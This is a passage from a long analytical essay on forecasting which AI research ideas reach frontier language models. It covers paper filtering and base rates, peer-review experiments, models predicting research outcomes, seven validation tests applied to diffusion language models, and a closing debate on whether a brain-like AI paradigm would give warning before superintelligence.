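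Three months later, Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang compared the two designs with equal numbers of parameters or equal computation. Conventional networks did better on images, text and sound, and KANs did better only at representing formulas. Conventional networks caught up on formulas when they used the same type of curve as KANs, which suggests that the curve was the main source of the KANs' advantage.

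Researchers still use Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) for scientific problems, where the resulting formulas can be easier to interpret. The published designs of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 include neither KANs nor capsule networks. Both ideas have so far been false positives for forecasting progress in frontier language models.

"So far" matters because convolutional networks could have been described the same way in 2005. They lacked data and computing power, but both were becoming more plentiful every year, whether or not anybody worked on neural networks. Capsule networks have had far more computing power available since 2017, but the problem that Mitterreiter and colleagues found gets worse as the networks grow. KANs lost most of their supposed advantage in a fair comparison. Waiting is therefore unlikely to help capsule networks or KANs the way it helped convolutional networks.

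A forecaster can also avoid the argument by giving each prediction a deadline and reporting success rates by the papers' age. Readers can check a claim like "four percent succeeded within 18 months", but "96 percent failed" counts methods that are merely late as failures. The same papers may have a different success rate after ten years.

### What a filter can do with a low base rate

Most papers are never useful, so a forecaster needs a way to discard them without losing the good ones. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 papers are useful and that a filter, such as a checklist or a panel of experts, keeps 60 percent of the useful papers and 5 percent of the rest. It would keep 12 useful papers and 499 useless ones. The useful share would rise nearly twelvefold, from 0.2 percent to only 2.3 percent.

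A second filter that keeps 80 percent of the remaining useful papers and 5 percent of the rest leaves about 9.6 useful papers and 25 useless ones. This raises the useful share to 28 percent, but the two filters together have discarded more than half of the original 20 useful papers.

The 28 percent figure holds only if the filters make unrelated mistakes, and real filters tend to make the same ones. If a paper reports a large gain because its baseline was badly tuned, the same misleading number impresses readers, reviewers and the people who cite the paper. If the second filter keeps 40 percent of the useless papers that passed the first one, instead of 5 percent, about 200 of them remain and only 4.6 percent of the remaining papers are useful.

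| Useless papers from the first filter that also pass the second | Useless papers left | Useful share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent filters) | 25 | 28% |
| 20% | 100 | 9% |
| 40% | 200 | 5% |

A replication can share the original's mistakes. Narang and colleagues tested a method in the codebase where its inventors had developed it, so success there added less evidence than success in unrelated software would have. Similarly, endorsements from five people who have all read the same results table may provide little more evidence than one endorsement.

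### Peer review and citations

Peer review already filters research, and NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice tested how consistently it does so. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, and the other committee rejected more than half of those. If the committees had chosen papers at random, that share would have been nearly four-fifths.

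The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions and got much the same result. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with different reviewers. Reviewers evidently agree on what to accept more often than chance would predict, but not by much.

Reviewers judge novelty, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims, rather than trying to predict which methods will help frontier models. Cortes and Lawrence later counted citations to the conference's 2014 papers. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no correlation with the number of citations.

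Conference acceptance would be a limited signal of usefulness even if reviewers never missed a useful paper. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, the share of useful papers among those accepted can be at most four times the share among all submissions, or 0.8 percent compared with 0.2 percent in the example. Decisions also take months, whereas the successful reinforcement learning methods in Pan's study typically entered a framework about a month after their preprints. A forecaster who waited for the reviews would often learn that a method's paper had been accepted only after the method had been adopted.

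Reviewers have rejected some influential work. NeurIPS rejected the 2014 paper in which Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. DeepSeek used a form of distillation to combine V4's specialist models. ICLR, another leading conference, rejected Mamba in 2024, before Nvidia and others built it into hybrid models. These cases are good reasons not to dismiss a paper because it was rejected, but they don't make rejection a promising sign, because these conferences reject most submissions and nearly all the rejected papers stay obscure.

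Citations have a similar problem with timing. In 2004 the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan gave the name "sleeping beauties" to papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then attract many citations. Qing Ke and colleagues searched for them among 22 million papers in 2015. They imagined a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, *c₀*, to those in its best year, *t_m*, and measured how far the actual citations *cₜ* fell below the line *ℓₜ*:

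*B* = Σₜ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*), for *t* from 0 to *t_m*

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero, while one with no citations in its first ten years and 50 in its eleventh scores 225. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree rather than a rare exception. Many of the most extreme cases gained attention when researchers in a different field discovered them, similar to how convolutional networks and preference learning reached language models.

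The measure can't help a forecaster find the next sleeping beauty, because nobody can calculate it until the paper's citations have risen. Before then, the paper looks like any other uncited one. High citation counts can also make a method look more promising than it is. Researchers have cited both the capsule and KAN papers thousands of times, partly in studies of why the methods disappointed. Citations are a reasonable record of what researchers are working on, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it will work.

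### Language models as judges of research ideas

Narang and colleagues, conference reviewers and citation analysts all needed a finished paper, but several groups have tried to predict results from a description of the idea alone. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and counted the idea that did better on most of a paper's benchmarks as the winner. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search the earlier literature. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data.

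The system chose correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The scoring was strict, since the researchers asked each question twice, reversing the order of the ideas the second time, and counted an answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect on the system's choices, but it was somewhat worse at recognising failed ideas that were long and complicated.

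Groups of experts also judged 45 of the pairs. The system was right on 29 of these (64.4 percent) and the experts on 22 (48.9 percent). The difference is seven pairs, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have raised the experts' score to 60 percent.

Individual experts sided with their group's majority 75.1 percent of the time, which the researchers compared with the 75.8 percent agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS 2021. But each expert's vote counts toward the majority, so even five people tossing coins would side with it 69 percent of the time. The experts agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, so a four-to-one vote among five specialists is weaker evidence for a forecaster than it seems.

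Published papers favour ideas that worked, so testing a predictor on them can overstate its accuracy. The team therefore also tested it on 33 unpublished comparisons from a study in which researchers had carried out new ideas, some of them proposed by an AI system. It got 21 right (63.6 percent). Choosing at random from each pair would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

In May 2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reported that much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, could learn the task after training on more than 10,000 pairs from public leaderboards. On new pairs from the same period and field as the training pairs, the best model scored 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. On leaderboards from other fields, using papers from 2024 or later, no model reached 50 percent. Random guessing scores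 25 percent under the same two-question rule, so some of what the models learned carried over, but their predictions were far from reliable. One model's explanations called an idea "more recent" although the descriptions contained no dates.

Newer general models do well on a narrower task without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues showed five models a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The programs were for eight small machine-learning competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

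Every model underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. This is a serious weakness for predicting capability gains, because the Transformer and a few other large advances account for so much of past progress. The researchers had also asked that half of the ideas make the program worse, so good and bad ideas were far more evenly balanced than among preprints.

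Suppose a model could recognise useful preprints with the same 82 percent accuracy, keeping 82 percent of the useful ones and 18 percent of the rest. This is a generous assumption. Applied to the original 10,000 papers in the filter calculation, the model would raise the useful share from 0.2 to 0.9 percent. Applied to the 35 papers left by two independent filters, it would raise the share from 28 to 64 percent. It would therefore be of little use on the full stream of preprints but very helpful for a shortlist, provided that its mistakes differ from those of the earlier filters. A model trained on the same exaggerated results that everyone else has read may repeat those mistakes.

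AI systems have made faster progress at choosing research experiments when they can see the results as they go. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems and had a separate AI system run the experiments they requested. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time, though the uncertainty range runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency. The model could also learn from each experiment, which someone reading a preprint can't do. Companies may not yet trust AI judgement with larger research decisions. According to *rTaste* (2026), the evaluation group METR found no evidence that any of four frontier developers relied on AI agents to set research agendas or budgets.

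### More papers, weaker signals

All of these filters now have to handle many more papers. arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make research faster and easier.

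On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while the organisation improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, notes that rejected submissions count towards it and that submissions to the AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. It did not reduce the total at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October.

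ArXiv also does not check whether results are correct. The Decoder reports that arXiv lacks the resources for detailed quality control. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-written text with obvious unchecked errors, such as invented references, but Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes doubts that the ban can be enforced on a large scale. Even if enforced, it would not stop authors from comparing their methods with weak baselines.

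If the number of useful papers doubles along with the total, the useful share stays the same and a forecaster just has more to read. But if the total doubles to 20,000 and the number of useful papers stays at 20, only 16 percent of the papers that pass both independent filters are useful, instead of 28 percent.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while the number in most other fields had changed little. Papers did not contain noticeably more results, and an AI review of 4,800 mathematical proofs found no fall in errors. Abstracts in language processing became more alike soon after ChatGPT appeared, which Brand attributes to researchers turning to the same subject. Similar papers can make the base rate of success misleadingly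 low. If 30 groups publish variations on one good idea and developers adopt a single version, 29 papers count as failures even though the idea succeeded. Forecasters may therefore do better to track families of methods than individual preprints.

AI tools can also weaken a filter directly. Clear writing, tidy code and many small experiments used to take effort, so they offered some evidence that the authors had been careful. As AI tools make these easier to produce, more useless papers will have them. If the first filter in the example let through 10 percent of the useless papers instead of 5, the useful share of the papers it kept would fall from 2.3 to 1.2 percent, just as if the number of useless papers had doubled. Evidence that is still hard to produce, such as a comparison at several model sizes or a successful test by a rival group, should lose less of its value.

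## Experiments that separate useful work from noise

Most of this hard-to-produce evidence comes from seven types of experiment. Ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, they are independent reproduction, comparison with an equally well-tuned baseline, ablation, trials across several tasks and codebases, tests at increasing model sizes, open competition, and a large training run by a party with no stake in the method.

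### Tests that a small team can run

Independent reproduction catches bugs, lucky runs and results that depend on details missing from the paper. The Danish tests of HRM-Text confirmed most of Sapient's scores for its own model but not its scores for some competing models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, who found many published scaling laws hard to reproduce and considered them unreliable when fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer. But a successful reproduction can mislead if it repeats flaws in the original procedure.

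Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method exposes false gains, such as those new optimizers showed against weak AdamW baselines. The standard historical example is *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), by Gábor Melis and colleagues. At the time, new recurrent networks were repeatedly setting records in language modelling. Melis and colleagues used an automatic search to tune several of these designs and the 20-year-old LSTM. With the right techniques to keep it from memorising its training text, the LSTM beat the newer designs and set records on two standard text collections. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) similarly matched the best results on a larger collection using well-tuned recurrent networks and no complex new architecture.

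Both studies were right about the designs they compared, but a tuned comparison ranks only the methods it includes, at the sizes tested. Neither study could show that the LSTM would remain the best design, and the Transformer, which had appeared a month before the study by Melis and colleagues, went on to surpass it.

Equal tuning also isn't enough if both methods get too little of it. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings for models with 4 million parameters, and only 7.9 percent of them came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of prediction error) of the best result. If two equally good methods each get four random tries, only one will come that close in about 40 percent of comparisons. With 64 tries each, that falls to about 1 percent.

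An ablation can show that a gain was credited to the wrong part of a system. ARC Prize, for example, found that HRM's score came mainly from repeated refinement rather than from its fast and slow modules. Ablations can also mislead when parts work only in combination. Removing Xiaomi's attention sink bias would have made its short attention window look like a mistake.

Testing on several tasks and in several codebases catches methods that suit only one benchmark or one piece of software. Most of the 51 Transformer variants that Narang and colleagues rebuilt failed this test. But small models may be too weak to show an improvement on these tasks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, language models do better than random guessing only after training with a lot of compute. A method that shows no gain on ten such benchmarks may still be useful.

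*DataDecide* (2025) offers a partial solution by measuring the probability a model assigns to correct answers instead of counting how many it gets right. With this finer measure, experiments using 0.01 percent of the compute could predict the outcome of more than 80 percent of comparisons between billion-parameter models, even on benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval.

### A ladder of model sizes

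A method can pass all of these tests at one model size and be useless in a larger model. Training models of several sizes with the method shows whether its advantage grows or shrinks. This trend matters as much as the advantage at any one size, since two methods' scaling curves can cross, and the one that works better in large models may do worse in every small one.

Lourie and colleagues demonstrated the value of a ladder by testing whether normalisation should come before each layer's main operation (pre-norm) or after it, as in the original Transformer (post-norm). The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. An influential 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for translation with plenty of training data. Lourie and colleagues trained both designs at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, trying at least 128 random settings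 at each size. They fitted curves to the results from the two smaller sizes and checked them against the largest. Pre-norm did better over this range and was much easier to tune. However, the researchers already knew the accepted answer, so this was an easier test than predicting how a new method would perform.

Ladders mislead when researchers extend the curves too far. When Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own irreducible error, the part that no amount of training can remove, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger size. Pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed that both designs had the same irreducible error. Small models' errors are so far above this minimum that their results can't show which assumption is right. The fitted curves worked for about a tenfold extrapolation, but beyond that, small sampling errors led to large disagreements between predictions.

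### Open contests and large runs

In an open contest with a fixed target, anyone can improve any method, so someone will probably beat a weak baseline that would go unchallenged in a paper. The NanoGPT speedrun gave Muon this kind of early test. But contests favour methods that suit their target. A method that helps only in models a thousand times larger would lose every round, so nobody would have a reason to keep entering it.

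A large training run reveals problems that appear only at scale, such as instability or a poor fit with the way developers divide a model among thousands of chips. A successful run is more convincing when the developer has no stake in the method, because inventors choose the baseline, the benchmarks and which results to publish. Moonshot did not invent Muon, so its use of Muon to train Kimi K2 was stronger evidence than another success by Muon's inventors would have been. But developers can seldom afford to train a second model of that size without the method, so a successful run shows that the method works at scale but not how much it helped. A failed run may only mean that the developer implemented the method badly.

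### Why outsiders can't run the decisive tests

If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model's size, compute grows with the square of that size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that training one model with a billion parameters then takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million parameters, or 65,536 models with 4 million. By the same rule, their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm, which included more than 1,500 models, used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at a billion parameters. One run at 100 billion parameters would use over 2,000 times as much compute as the entire comparison.

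Outsiders can therefore afford careful experiments only on small models. How much these experiments reveal about large models depends on the difference in size. *DataDecide* trained models on 25 text collections. The ranking of these collections at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two would produce the better billion-parameter model about 80 percent of the time. That is useful, but the larger models were only about seven times the size of the smaller ones. If each further sevenfold increase reversed one pair in five at random, the original ranking would be right only 61 percent of the time at about 44 billion parameters. The true figure is probably higher, because large differences between collections tend to persist.

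The right measurement also depends on what researchers change. Lourie and colleagues restrict their approach to changes in the model itself. When two models learn from the same data, equal loss implies roughly equal capabilities, so researchers can compare designs by loss alone. This does not hold when the training data differ, so *DataDecide* measures the probability of correct answers on each benchmark.

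The cost barrier also limits how much warning a forecaster can get. A forecaster who waits for a public near-frontier result will make fewer mistakes but have almost no lead time, because the company that ran the test may already have adopted the method. Forecasting years ahead means relying on tests that could turn out to be wrong.

### How diffusion language models work

Diffusion language models are good candidates for these tests because several developers have built capable ones, but their value to frontier models is still in doubt. They start with noise and refine many tokens together, much as image generators do with pixels, while conventional (autoregressive) models write one token at a time.

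In the masked version, the noise consists of hidden tokens. For each training text, a program picks a random number *t* between zero and one and hides each token with probability *t*. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Its loss is the average over many texts of

−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | visible text)

where the sum covers the hidden tokens *xᵢ*. Dividing by *t* keeps texts with few hidden tokens from counting for too little. To write, the model starts with every position hidden, predicts them all, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and repeats the process for the rest.

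According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google's DiffusionGemma is a diffusion model that fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and refines them in about 12 passes. It then adds the finished block to the text and starts another. This is fast because, when a conventional model serves a single user, the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory again for each token. A diffusion model uses each fetch to work on many tokens. It does more arithmetic per token, but it does so while the chip would otherwise be idle.

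The drawback is that the model chooses tokens in the same pass independently of one another. If "New York" and "San Francisco" are both plausible, it might write "New Francisco", although it may correct the mistake in a later pass.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

LLaDA was an early sign that diffusion could produce a general language model. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA was competitive overall with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a conventional model of the same size. By December 2025, Bie, Cao and colleagues had scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*.

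In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) again trained a model with 8 billion parameters, but on 12 trillion tokens. Their base model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for the conventional Qwen2.5 7B. After fine-tuning, the diffusion model scored 67.1 on a slightly different set of benchmarks, well behind Qwen's 77.1. The researchers attribute much of this gap to Qwen's reinforcement learning, which their model did not receive.

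Commercial developers have concentrated on speed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* presents an experimental 2025 model, and the open-weight DiffusionGemma followed in June 2026. The start-up Inception has gone furthest in selling the technology. According to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, Mercury 2 responds in 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 seconds for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

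In October 2026, Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduced Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and writes 1,068 tokens per second. It outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks and is four to eight times as fast. OpenAI and Anthropic optimised those two models for speed, and neither is a flagship.

No flagship frontier model is known to use diffusion. *Mythos阴影里谷歌悄悄发模型，速度暴涨4倍* (一水, June 2026) described GPT, Claude and Gemini as all autoregressive, and no public evidence of a change has appeared since.

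### The seven tests applied to diffusion

Diffusion could help frontier models by generating text faster, or by producing a model at least as good as a conventional one for the same training compute. These claims should be judged separately. Faster generation might improve capability indirectly by letting a model do more reasoning in the same time, but diffusion would be a better way to train a flagship model only if it matched or exceeded conventional quality for the same training compute.

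The claim about speed passes the test of independent reproduction. Google, Inception and Nvidia (*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, 2026) have each built models that write several tokens per pass. Google also measured Inception's Mercury 2 at 600 tokens per second through its public interface. This was well below the 1,009 that Inception reports on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but about twice the speed of Google's own conventional model.

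The claim about quality fails. Some of LLaDA's creators had found that a diffusion model needed about 16 times as much training compute as a conventional one to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* and got 17.8 times. Part of that gap came from scoring the diffusion model as if it revealed tokens in random order, when in use it first reveals the tokens it is most confident about. Scoring the same models in that order reduced the gap to 12.8 times, so the reproduction had confirmed a figure that was too high.

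Google's tests also suggest that reproduced scores can be misleading. LLaDA 2.1 solved 80 percent of the AIME competition problems but only 45 percent of the school problems in GSM8K and 7 percent of a multilingual version of GSM8K. A model that can solve the competition problems shouldn't fail the easy ones, so the low scores probably have more to do with the test settings than with the model.

Wang and colleagues also tested newer designs that combine block diffusion with separate layers for reading the finished text and refining the new block. In block diffusion, the model writes one block after another and refines tokens in parallel only within each block. The gap with the equally tuned autoregressive baseline fell to 7.8 times with blocks of 32 tokens and to 3.0 times with blocks of four. But a block of one token would be ordinary autoregressive writing, so these designs needed less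 training compute largely because they gave up the parallel writing that makes diffusion attractive.

All of these models used the same learning rate and batch size, so better tuning might change the results. Tuning is unlikely to close a 12.8-fold gap, but it could account for much of a threefold one. The researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap, since one of them, Volodymyr Kuleshov, had helped invent both newer designs.

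The results from Nie and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion, because their base model slightly outperformed Qwen2.5 with two-thirds as much training text. However, Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and a team working in 2026 could choose better text. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford a fully matched comparison.

Diffusion is faster than a strong baseline when few people are using the chip. DiffusionGemma averaged 1,479 tokens per second for a single user. Gemma 4, the conventional model that Google converted into DiffusionGemma, reached 303 with speculative decoding, in which the model checks several quickly drafted tokens at once. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 began to produce more text in total, although Google had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for that kind of load.

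**Ablation of the claimed cause.** DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right with the same weights, which separates the effect of parallel writing from that of the conversion:

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, parallel | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |

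Parallel writing accounts for about four-fifths of the loss in mathematics but less than a third of the loss in programming. It also makes the model faster, but the speed depended on further training too. After the first stage of conversion, DiffusionGemma produced about five tokens per pass. That would have made it only slightly faster than Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, because each pass takes roughly three times as long as a conventional model's. Google then used reinforcement learning and trained the model to finish in fewer passes, which raised the figure to nearly 20 tokens per pass. The claim about speed therefore holds, but the claim about quality fails because the same weights do better without diffusion.

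Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that the result of an ablation can depend on the measure used. Switching to blocks of 32 tokens reduced the compute gap by 7 percent under the old scoring and by 25 percent under the new scoring.

**Several tasks and codebases.** DiffusionGemma scored below Gemma 4 on all 20 benchmarks in Google's report, by 0.4 points on GSM8K and by 19.2 on AIME. Wang and colleagues also found that conventional models trained with equal compute scored higher on average across eight simpler benchmarks. Mercury 2 did better in Google's tests, beating Gemma 4 on AIME by 91.7 to 88.3 but losing on GPQA Diamond by 75.2 to 82.3. Inception has not published Mercury 2's size, so we can learn little about training compute from that comparison. The speed advantage was much more consistent, with DiffusionGemma writing between 950 and 1,870 tokens per second on the 15 benchmarks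 for which Google gives separate figures.

Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models of different sizes with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs each, which took 136,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. Loss fell slightly faster with compute for the original diffusion design than for the conventional model, with exponents of 0.0659 and 0.0618. If both trends continued to 10²⁴ FLOPs, the diffusion model would need about 7 times as much compute to reach the same loss, down from 12.8 times. The curves would meet only above 10³⁶ FLOPs, about a trillion times the compute that Moonshot used for Kimi K2. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but it shows how little the trend helps. For the newer design with blocks of 32 tokens, the gap would hardly shrink.

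The researchers checked their curves with three times as much compute. Every loss was about 1.1 percent higher than predicted, but the difference in loss between the conventional model and the 32-token design was 0.297, almost exactly the predicted 0.294. A ladder may therefore predict the gap between two methods better than it predicts either method's loss.

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. In models of up to 570 million parameters, diffusion that starts from random tokens scaled slightly better than masked diffusion, and the researchers thought it might eventually outscale autoregressive training. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Sahoo and colleagues found a 23-fold compute gap for this type of diffusion. The claim about quality has failed so far. Mercury 3 suggests that large diffusion models can stay fast,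 but nobody has published a speed comparison across matched models of increasing size.

**Open competition.** None of these results comes from an open contest, so this test has not yet been run. The winner could depend on the target. Conventional models would probably reach a fixed loss with less compute, while diffusion models would have the advantage if the goal were to give one user a correct answer as quickly as possible.

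**A large training run by a party with no stake in the method.** Several large diffusion models exist, but none meets this standard. LLaDA 2.0 shares researchers with the original LLaDA, and Inception's business depends on diffusion. Google comes closest because it has far more invested in conventional models, but its DiffusionGemma model has only 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active for each token. Google also built it from a finished conventional model instead of training it from scratch.

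| Test | Faster writing for a single user | Equal quality for the same training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reproduction | Passed | Failed |
| Equally tuned baseline | Passed | Failed |
| Ablation | Passed | Failed |
| Several tasks and codebases | Passed | Failed |
| Ladder of model sizes | Not yet run | Failed so far |
| Open competition | Not yet run | Not yet run |
| Large run by a party with no stake | Not yet run | Not yet run |

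Developers can avoid part of the compute gap by converting a model they already have. Google's conversion used less than 10 percent as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. Diffusion is therefore more likely to reach frontier models as a fast mode alongside ordinary text generation than as a replacement for it. The most informative affordable result would be a conversion of a much larger model that kept its scores on hard mathematics and remained faster when serving more than 32 users at once.

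To reverse the conclusion about quality, a developer with no diffusion product to sell would have to train a diffusion model and a matched conventional model at around 10²⁴ FLOPs, tune each separately, and find that the diffusion model was at least as good. The conclusion could also change if developers ran short of text before compute. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which masked diffusion eventually overtook conventional training when both were trained repeatedly on the same limited data. Training a matched pair on repeated text at around 10²⁴ FLOPs would be an even better test.

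## Whether a new paradigm would give warning

Diffusion models learn from the same text as conventional language models and do the same job, so researchers could compare the two long before diffusion was competitive. If a system learned in a completely different way, researchers might not be able to make such a comparison until late in its development. People who have thought about this disagree on whether a new paradigm would look irrelevant until it was almost too late, would first appear in weaker versions, or would continue the trend that forecasters already extrapolate.

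### A system that looks irrelevant until late

The most pessimistic case comes from Byrnes (2025), who argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of AI, which learns the way the brain does, to get there, probably in 5 to 25 years. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive that language models can't, developers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, over 0 to 2 years, to make it superintelligent. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models develop into superintelligence, allows millions of person-years for that last stage.

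Byrnes starts from the brain because it proves that a suitable algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has roughly 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that begins with random settings. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people have used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, which their ancestors on the savannah did not need. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and that decades of research have not uncovered.

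The brain doesn't prove that the algorithm is easy to find or that language models lack it. One commenter quoted Beren Millidge, whom they trusted as a neuroscientist, as writing that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several newer architectures match the Transformer without doing much better, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. If so, a brain-like design may have no large advantage.

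Byrnes expects little warning mainly because brain-like AI would not learn by imitation. A language model picks up human knowledge by predicting human text, so even an early version can do something useful. Byrnes compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, which started from random play and had to improve from there. For most of its training, such a system would be worse than a language model at nearly everything people pay for, and few people would notice it. But once it reached human understanding through its own learning, it could keep improving, whereas he thinks imitation stops working well once a model has learned what people already know. The brain-like system would therefore become superintelligent soon after it became useful. Byrnes doesn't rule out both happening within a week, during a single training run.

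Byrnes also expects the system to need very little compute. LSTMs and Transformers have different scaling curves, so the curves for language models needn't apply to a new paradigm. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train human-level AI from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which implies at most 2 × 10²² for the new system. Another commenter put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOPs at roughly $200,000, and at that rate 2 × 10²² would cost around $13,000. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that without selling a product or renting a data centre, the activities outsiders can most easily observe. The compute figure is the weakest part of the case, because it depends on Byrnes's own opinions about which computations the brain performs.

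The crucial work would probably still be public. Byrnes expects researchers to work towards brain-like AI by "playing with toy models, and publishing stuff on arXiv and GitHub". But he expects this work to look like probabilistic programming does today, a specialised field with a few good benchmark results and some enthusiastic supporters, and many papers fit that description. It would fail the tests that a forecaster can apply to Muon or diffusion, because it would have no competitive language results, no large training run and no adoption by a rival. Relaxing those tests would produce many more false alarms like the forecast based on HRM.

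Tests that don't favour any paradigm might help a little. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or how fast one trained only on material up to 1700 could work out general relativity. A small system that learned new games as quickly as people do would deserve attention even if it couldn't write an email. But Byrnes's forecast implies that these scores would also stay unimpressive until the last two years, so a forecaster watching them would still get the signal late.

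### Why weaker versions might come first

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, is a prominent defender of the opposite view. As Byrnes presents the argument, an AI without a human-level learning algorithm can still run faster than a person, grow larger and work as many copies. If these advantages are so valuable, developers will use them to make up for a mediocre algorithm well before they have a good one. In Christiano's scenario, AI therefore has obvious economic effects before superintelligence, and world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

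Byrnes replies that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck let the system do impressive work but kept it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he couldn't see what that bottleneck would be. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed compute as the bottleneck in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. An early brain-like system might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat them at some tasks. Greenblatt expects somebody with a large cluster to build a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

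Removing a thousandfold inefficiency would take about six and a half years at the rate Ho and his colleagues estimated for language models, and three years at Ho's later guess of 10x a year. Byrnes denies that such rates would apply to a brain-like system. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that any long series of small improvements in language models comes from their reliance on data and compute, which such a system would not share.

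Both men cite game-playing programs. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt replies that chess and Go programs in general took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from the level of a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to far better than any human (7.5 standard deviations). For AI systems in general, he expects a tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations when they are matching top humans. At that rate, the same gain would take almost 40,000 times as much compute.

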